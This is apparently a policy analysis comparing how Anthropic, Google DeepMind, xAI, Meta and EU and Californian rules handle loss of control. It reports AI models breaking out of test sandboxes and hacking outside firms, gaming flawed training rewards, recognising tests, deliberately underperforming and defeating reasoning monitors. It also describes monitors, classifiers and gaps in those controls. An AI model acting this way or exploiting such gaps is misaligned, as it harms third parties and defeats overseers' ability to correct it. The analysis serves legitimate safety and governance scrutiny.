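| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

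This table omits the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and nobody can be sure how good its safeguards are. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case, because it would have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about other developers. It says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April the policy has stated explicitly that it is free to pause.

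### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only to models above the threshold for automated research, so the wording of that threshold affects which models they cover. Anthropic has changed the part about acceleration several times.

| Version | In force from | What counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A dramatic increase in the rate of effective scaling |
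| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI's overall capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress at double the rate reached without significant help from AI, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend is likely to accelerate further |

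In version 3.4, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition, and doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily meet it. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so that effective computing power grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, as much as it normally would in two. Anthropic also requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.

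The July revision clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, a case the earlier wording had left open. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what people could have achieved alone. Anthropic would not count this doubling because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives some reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate.

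This definition of a runaway process is coherent, but the threshold would give a late warning. In the steady case, a company would already depend on AI for half its progress, and its models would have many opportunities to interfere with their successors. Anthropic would have to address that danger under its separate threshold for misaligned models, where it has promised to describe the risk but has not promised a delay.

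### How a Risk Report covers unreleased models

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the relevant threats, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also list noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report.

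Each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers any internally deployed model that Anthropic has decided could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if it finds between reports that an internal model poses risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public.

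These rules require more than a check at release, but they start from deployment. A model that exists only in training runs and tests is not clearly covered, such as the prototype mainly responsible for OpenAI's July incident, which was being evaluated at the time. A report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic may leave out anything that happened after that date.

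The main check before internal deployment is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated Anthropic employee who approves the relevant decisions on developing or deploying models. The policy does not require anyone outside the company to examine the model before internal deployment. If Anthropic starts using an in-scope model between reports, it must later explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

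The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approve the reports, then share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that its contribution to the risk is relatively small because of other companies' models.

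The report of 14 August 2026 applied these rules and included an unreleased internal model that Anthropic called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release it. A disclosure tied to public releases would have left this model out.

The report also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on a large body of conversations with contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic corrected its February assessment of chemical and biological risk. The lapse concerned misuse, but it affects how far one can trust the reports on other subjects too, because Anthropic had assessed a risk without knowing that an important safeguard was off. The disclosure also shows that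 Anthropic will admit such mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company revealed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

### The August case on misalignment

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In April, it had rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and had warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

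Anthropic supports the new rating with four claims: its models have limited ability to do serious harm covertly, the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and its safeguards would probably limit any remaining harm. The last three claims would matter more if a model could do serious harm unnoticed, because Anthropic would then have to rely on the model's tendencies and on the safeguards around it.

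The claim about covert ability depends on tests of what a model can do without attracting attention. These tests can measure a new model's ability only if more capable models still score higher. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A model might also underperform on purpose, either because a person told it to or to get itself deployed or monitored less. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

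Known misalignment is easier to study because Anthropic has examples. It has identified two faults in its July incidents, both of which it had described in earlier publications about its models. One is motivated reasoning, as when a model explains away signs that it is attacking a real system. The other is recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The damage in those incidents was limited, which somewhat supports the claim that these faults are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the report describes the situation on 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began the search that uncovered the break-ins, so its assessment did not have to consider how much damage the incidents caused.

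To argue that it has not missed something much worse, Anthropic needs evidence about aims that a model has not displayed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) started from prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how difficult it is to produce a model with coherent or subtle misalignment. It then turned to the results of alignment tests before deployment. The prior expectations are useful because they do not depend on a model behaving honestly in a test, but they get weaker as new models and training methods differ more from the old ones.

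Anthropic admits that its models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour, and that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how many good results came from models that had noticed the test.

The remaining claim, that safeguards would limit the harm, depends on the protections around Anthropic's internal agents. These include sandboxes or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents, review of infrastructure code changes before they take effect, and retrospective monitoring of coding agents. At the end of August, Anthropic conceded that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The claim was therefore much better supported for a model doing ordinary work inside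 the company than for one being tested for hacking elsewhere.

Models' awareness of testing may be the most serious weakness in the case, because it affects three of the claims. A model that recognises tests could hide its abilities and appear well aligned. Anthropic also says that its models may understand their oversight better than researchers think, which would make it easier for them to exploit gaps in the monitoring. The case would be stronger if the evidence for each claim could hold up even if the other claims failed. Anthropic's confidence in a "low" rating seems reasonable for the models of that summer, which had left plenty of traces when they misbehaved. The same reasoning would be much less convincing for a model that was better at hiding its misbehaviour.

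### METR's agreement and its objections

In its external reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR has found the conclusions easier to accept than the arguments. One review covered only the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had given the reviewers additional non-public material.

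METR (2026) published an updated version of the review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside review can therefore lead a company to improve its case, though in this instance Opus 4.6 was already in use.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR's review also questioned the method of the August report but affirmed that the risk was low. This is more reassuring about the models the report covered than about the process, because a weak argument can lead to the right conclusion about a fairly safe model and then the wrong one about its more dangerous successor. If outsiders agree for their own reasons, the public is relying on their judgement rather than on Anthropic's argument.

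In November, METR examined how much Anthropic's AI progress was accelerating, which bears directly on the policy's threshold. It studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR believed that help from AI accounted for much of the acceleration.

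The estimate is very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, so Anthropic could be far from a doubling or well past one. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that progress was accelerating but judged that the acceleration fell short of the policy's definition. In September, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

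METR's Ajeya Cotra read the new findings together with the policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would do a separate analysis.

If Anthropic accepted Cotra's reading, its models would count as highly capable, and the two commitments to delay would apply if their other conditions were met. Anthropic would also have to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on those models if it had removed important information from the report. Anthropic itself decides whether its models count as highly capable. It also removed parts of METR's November report before publication, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have less evidence than METR did on whether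 the acceleration is likely to continue.

### Changes to training and testing

The policy did not specify what Anthropic should do when it learned in July that its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains) for several weeks.

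Before restarting its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model probes its surroundings aggressively, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is quicker than a system that only raises an alarm, but it can only block what it detects. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

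It searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration errors but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

Monitoring is harder in reinforcement learning because training changes the model's behaviour. If a blocked action lowers the score, the model may learn to act in ways that the classifier does not detect. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion but did not explain how. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

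Anthropic resumed external evaluations after asking partners to follow new practices when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner confirms that the task can be solved.
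- The prompt sets limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and makes no claims about what the model can reach.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The rule about prompts addresses the false statement about internet access that misled Claude in the earlier tests. An instruction not to go online still applies if the sandbox fails.

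Some of Anthropic's interventions in training came before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors and changed the training environments.

By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored them only after repairs. Even with the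 new checks, some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It placed the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, where another AI made up the results of every action so that no real systems were at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less.

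The experiment is good evidence that environments which reward cheating can cause severe misbehaviour, because Anthropic compared the model before and after training in them. It is weaker evidence about how much of the July misbehaviour came from this cause, since a normal training run contains a much smaller share of flawed environments. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. The experiment still gives a practical reason to put safeguards into training, because a developer that waits until release to look for these faults may already have been training them into the model for months.

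### The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month, according to CNA's report on the October stock-market filing. The delay was meant to guard against theft, whereas Anthropic paused reinforcement learning because of its models' own behaviour.

Some accounts of Anthropic's measures mention a six-week pretraining delay. This may well be the delay of more than a month described in the reported filing, which mentions only one new base model, but the link is unconfirmed. The reported filing gives neither the six-week figure nor any dates. The August post does not mention a pretraining delay, only that some researchers moved from pretraining to security and safeguards as part of a company-wide effort that began in April.

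The same uncertainty applies to a reported 14-day wait before new models may help build their successors. Neither version 3.4 of the policy nor the August post contains such a rule, so any wait would be a practice that Anthropic could end without amending its policy. A wait would be a sensible response to the risk that a model passes its faults on to its successors, because testers would have two weeks to look for signs of sabotage or cheating before the model worked on the next one's code or training data. How much this helped would depend on whether testers could extend the wait if they found something. The policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis, so the wait could also end about two weeks before Anthropic had to publish anything about the model.

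### Whether version 3 still binds Anthropic

Critics' main objection is that Anthropic abandoned its promise just as it might have become hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. He regards the new policy as a plan without real commitments that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. He also points out that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account, doing less than it recommends is not enough.

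GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is less critical. Its review, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice. GovAI values the greater transparency, though this still depends largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

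Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3 among his complaints about Anthropic, along with its heavy spending on automating AI research. He also objected that a separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its delay of Mythos, its strict biological filters and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He added that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions disadvantaged Anthropic but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

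Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not fully answer the objection, which is about what the company must do when it would rather continue. The 2026 pauses have the same limitation, because Anthropic chose when to begin and end them. It has since warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

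Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more general defence. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He also believes that careful developers can make AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He argues that Anthropic can set an example that its rivals feel pressure to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

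This defence depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If they would take the lead with weaker safeguards, a unilateral promise to stop could make the world less safe. But a binding promise might persuade some rivals to make their own, and a company that drops its promise in advance cannot find out whether it would. Amodei now wants the law to slow all frontier developers together, which would remove most of the competitive reason for avoiding fixed limits.

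## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta published new versions of their frameworks between April and June 2026. Since then, Google has disclosed that Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during tests, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, and Meta has disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. The new frameworks differ considerably in what they require while a model is still in training.

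### Google DeepMind's levels for stealth and AI research

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, dealt mainly with people misusing models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a first approach to the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The approach focused on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. For example, a model might conclude that it is more likely to finish a task if nobody is watching it. The company wanted to detect when a model could reason this way well enough to threaten human control.

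These instrumental reasoning levels were exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, merged them with automated AI research into a single risk domain. It was still the newest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page at the end of July.

Version 3.1 keeps the original idea as the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it is running in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

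The new level ranks lower than the instrumental reasoning levels. Those were Critical Capability Levels, which Google reserves for severe harm, while the new one is a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. But it comes with a definite procedure. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

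The two thresholds for AI research are still critical levels. Google recommends a level of protection for each model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control | Whatever Google judges adequate |
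| Research acceleration | People have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | RAND level 3 |
| Research automation | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | RAND level 4 |

Google does not say how much faster progress has to become, whereas Anthropic requires a doubling. A model also reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it and progress has sped up. Google tries to compensate by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. It can also use data on its own research, which may reveal a change sooner than a test would.

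Stealth is easier to test in advance. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, presents tests of both abilities and shows, using the Gemini models of the time, how to argue that a model is safe because it lacks these abilities. A model that fails the tests very likely cannot scheme successfully, meaning pursue a hidden aim by deceiving its developer. The argument would be misleading if a model failed on purpose, and it no longer works once a model passes.

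This argument may be getting weaker as Google's models improve. In October Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its newest model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Argon is much more aware of being tested and that Google could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds. He adds that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. This weakness gives some protection, since a model would find it difficult to do complicated harmful work while hiding its reasoning, but later models may not have it.

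### Where Google DeepMind requires a safety case

Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical capability level. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Version 3.1 replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", a criterion that depends on what employees use the model for. Google's examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better criterion than scale, because one agent with control over a security system could do more damage than thousands of agents summarising documents. Before staff use a model for high-risk work, Google has to complete the safety case and an internal body has to approve it.

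This requirement applies only at the two research levels. If a model was very good at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research, Google would have to assess the remaining risk but would not need a safety case. Google could also decide that the model needed no extra safeguards because it was very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgement would be hard to defend for a model that can recognise tests and get around its overseers.

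Training is largely outside these rules. For all three levels in the table, Google states that its deployment safeguards are not required for "further development". The condition for development is adequate protection of the weights. Google notes that this also protects against a model stealing its own weights. However, it does not stop a model from attacking someone else's systems during a training run. Tests are not clearly covered either, because Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use.

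In its framework, Google promises safeguards and risk assessments throughout a model's life, including during training, but only "as appropriate". The only assessment tied to a specific point comes before a model's first external deployment, and Google may skip it for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Google might therefore never have to do a full assessment of a model it didn't release, unless it decided for itself that one was needed.

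Google treats the behaviour of its rivals more carefully than OpenAI does. When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it may consider that a rival's model has the same ability and weaker protection. It does not list this as a consideration for misalignment, where the reasoning hardly applies. For security, however, Google may accept protection that only matches what other companies give similar models. If the whole industry had weak security, Google could fall well short of level 4 and still comply.

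*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its thin governance section. That section is a single paragraph that doesn't name who makes the decisions. Where Google has to approve a safety case, the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

### xAI's honesty limit

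In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* with a much simpler test for loss of control. xAI would deploy a system only if it was dishonest in less than half of the cases on the MASK benchmark.

MASK first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes. It then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by giving it the role of a spokesperson with something to hide. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, not if the model is merely mistaken.

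Honesty is relevant to control because the people who supervise a model rely partly on its own account of what it has done, and a model that lies about this is harder to correct. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of dishonesty. A numerical limit also lets outsiders check whether a company has kept to its rule. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) singled out xAI and the company Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, which most other policies lacked.

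*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, claims that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". One reason to agree is that a model that lies because its instructions push it to may simply be obedient, whereas loss of control is more likely to involve a model that acts against its instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to lie to a user, and an honest account of the attack would not have prevented it.

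xAI did not treat even this lenient limit as strict. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes how the company dismissed the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, on the grounds that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The rule contained no such exception. This was also an odd kind of model to exempt, because an agent that writes and runs code has more opportunity to cause trouble than one that only answers questions.

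### What replaced the limit

At the end of December, xAI (2025) published a successor framework to comply with a new Californian law, in which it still promised quantitative thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) does not mention MASK or set a numerical limit on dishonesty.

The new version covers more stages of a model's development. xAI applies its risk process "as appropriate" to the various phases of training and to individual checkpoints. It will continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, whereas the 2025 limit was a condition for deployment. xAI still measures deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it tests agents in sandboxes.

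xAI's framework refers to risk tiers and thresholds for each category but does not set them out or specify what would make a risk unacceptable. It leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. The company must carry out a full assessment at least once a year. It may test more often after events such as an updated release or a serious incident, but none of the examples it lists is a training milestone. A model could therefore become much more capable during a training run without reaching any fixed point at which xAI had to make a decision.

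xAI also calls precise loss-of-control scenarios "speculative". It argues that many of them assume an ability to hack, for instance because a model would need it to copy itself across servers, and that it already tracks this ability as part of its work on misuse. This is reasonable for the most dramatic scenarios. But when Gemini models broke into three companies, they guessed passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two. A developer that relied on measuring advanced hacking skill could easily miss a model that was merely persistent.

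### The two kinds of control Meta tests for

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, adds loss of control as a third risk area. Meta defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which people have lost the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain it.

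The thresholds apply much earlier than this definition suggests. Meta believes that many routes to a catastrophe involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it tests whether a model could defeat two of them, Meta's ability to evaluate the model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. Meta assumes that a disaster would eventually follow and does not try to predict which one, so it does not have to estimate deaths or financial losses for an event that has never happened.

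Meta evaluates each model in two stages:

| What Meta could lose | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to evaluate a model before deployment | Consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or adapts its performance to a test designed to draw this out | Does research typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or speeds up AI progress substantially; or recognises tests and adapts to them without detection |
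| The ability to monitor a model in operation | Carries out a conflicting side task with little loss of performance on its main task | While doing so, also identifies the monitoring and evades or disables it without detection |

In an example of the side task, a model might repair a program for a user while secretly planting a flaw in it. The repair must be good enough that nobody would suspect anything without a monitor. A model that passes any of the first-stage tests moves on to the second stage, while one that passes none needs no specific safeguards against loss of control. Meta reported in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that Muse Spark, a model it released the same month, lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose these risks.

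Meta gives a more concrete measure of faster AI progress than Google does. The measure is whether a model masters new benchmarks within six months of their publication, across several fields such as mathematics and agentic work. This has to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders could check much of this, but the result also depends on how difficult the new benchmarks are, so the measure could miss a speed-up in AI progress or indicate one that hasn't happened.

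The second stage also includes tests of what a model tends to do. Meta's example criteria are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on another test, Agent Misalignment. Meta does not say which MASK score it means. If it is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still meet the criterion, which would make Meta's limit looser than xAI's old one. Meta uses these results alongside the capability tests, so a model with a good honesty score must still go through the rest of the assessment.

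### When Meta would hold back development

Meta classifies a model as High or Critical if it could substantially contribute to one of the company's threat scenarios. A model is High if the danger comes from deploying it, and Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and Meta then needs sufficient safeguards before doing any more work on it. A model is also Critical if deploying it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned setting.

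Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment. The Critical level can therefore apply to a training run or a hacking test, even if no employee uses the model for real work. Google's rules on safety cases do not cover training or testing without such use. Meta also considers loss of control about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use.

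Under its 2025 framework, Meta would have stopped developing a Critical model only if it could not mitigate the risk, and the 2026 version also forbids it to continue without adequate safeguards. The change log nevertheless records that the measure for such a model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which sounds weaker. More models could now reach the thresholds, because a substantial contribution to a scenario is generally enough, whereas in 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" one.

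Meta is vague about its safeguards against loss of control. It lists work it intends to do, such as expanding its detection systems and preparing safety cases in advance, whereas for biological weapons it gives figures for how often a model must refuse dangerous requests. One passage allows development of a Critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", while another requires the risk to be moderate or lower. Meta limits security for a Critical model's weights to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

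The gap most relevant to the events of 2026 is in containment. Meta discusses models that get past an organisation's boundaries, for instance by stealing their own weights during an evaluation, but classes this as an "emerging" outcome, which it will study before setting a threshold. Its two existing thresholds would apply to a model that hid its behaviour from monitors, but not necessarily to one that openly got out through an internet connection someone had left open.

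Meta's framework is still clearer than xAI's about who decides and what follows from a test result. It names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the responsible officials. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside ranking of AI companies, places Meta fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition, and xAI seventh, down from fourth, with a failing grade. But the index covers six areas of safety, so these changes may have had little to do with the frameworks.

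### One model under the three frameworks

A hypothetical model called Heron is halfway through reinforcement learning. It lies in only 10% of cases on MASK, and no test has detected misbehavior. It could already replace any of its developer's AI research teams at about the same cost, although nobody has used it for real work.

Under Google's framework, Heron would have reached the automation level, which depends on what a model can do. It would not have reached the acceleration level, because nobody has used it to speed up research. Google could continue training as long as it considered the weights adequately protected, but it would need an approved safety case once staff wanted to use Heron for AI research. Heron's honesty would support that safety case but would not remove the need for one. This assumes that Google had already assessed Heron, which the framework does not strictly require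 at this stage.

Under xAI's 2025 framework, Heron would have passed the honesty test easily, and its skill at research would have made no difference. Under the 2026 version, xAI could continue training only if it considered the risk acceptable. But automated research is not one of the framework's four risk domains, so the company would have to treat it as part of loss of control or identify it as a separate risk. xAI could reasonably judge Heron's risk acceptable or unacceptable without breaking a stated limit.

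Meta's framework would require the most during training. Heron would pass the two-hour test and then the research test, so Meta would have to carry out further threat modelling and prepare a safety case to decide whether the model was High or Critical. The relevant scenario is that AI development becomes so fast that Meta can no longer evaluate what emerges. Heron could be rated Critical because Meta counts building tools around a model as part of development, and connecting Heron to research tools could start that acceleration. The argument for High is that a model nobody uses does not accelerate anything. If Meta accepted the argument for Critical, it would have to put safeguards in place before continuing.

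| Stage | Google DeepMind | xAI (2026) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Adequate protection of the weights | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | Second-stage tests and further analysis; if Critical, safeguards before training continues |
| Staff use Heron for AI research | Safeguards and an approved safety case | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
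| Public release | Safeguards and an approved safety case | Evaluations, and a judgement that the risk is acceptable | The same safeguards, and a published report |

If Heron lied in 60% of cases instead, xAI's old limit would have blocked its deployment but not its training. Heron might just meet Meta's example limit, depending on which score Meta uses. Google sets no figure for honesty, so it would have to decide how much the result weakened the safety case.

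Now suppose the developer wants to test Heron's hacking ability halfway through training, with its usual refusals switched off. Google's framework would require no safeguards beyond those for the weights. xAI would use a sandbox, but its framework sets no standard for the sandbox's security. Meta would have to add safeguards before the test only if it had already classified Heron as Critical. OpenAI would have to monitor the test under the rules it adopted after its own incident, whatever risk level it had assigned to the model.

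## The European Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law

European and Californian law limit how freely Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their frameworks. Both require the largest developers to manage the risk of loss of control, and both give the authorities some power to check that they do. But the European rules apply to models that companies put on the market, and California requires reports only for very serious incidents. A company may therefore not have to tell a regulator in either place if its unreleased model breaks into someone else's computers during a test.

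### Loss of control in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose harms could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

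A Code of Practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

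The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models.

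The definition contains no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A developer would have to consider a model that kept running after staff tried to stop it, even if the model had done nothing harmful yet.

Signatories to the Code set their own tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must leave a margin for uncertainty. They should also consider what a model tends to do and which tools it can use. Because the Code does not set the tiers itself, two signatories could set different limits on acceptable risk.

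A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may be based on time, computing power, stage of development or the tools available to the model. A signatory that chose new tools as a trigger would have to test a model before giving it internet access in a training run, but a signatory could also choose triggers that rarely occur.

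Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Google accepted this condition in Europe by signing the Code. It is broader and stricter than the condition in Google DeepMind's own framework, which mainly requires adequate protection of the weights for further development.

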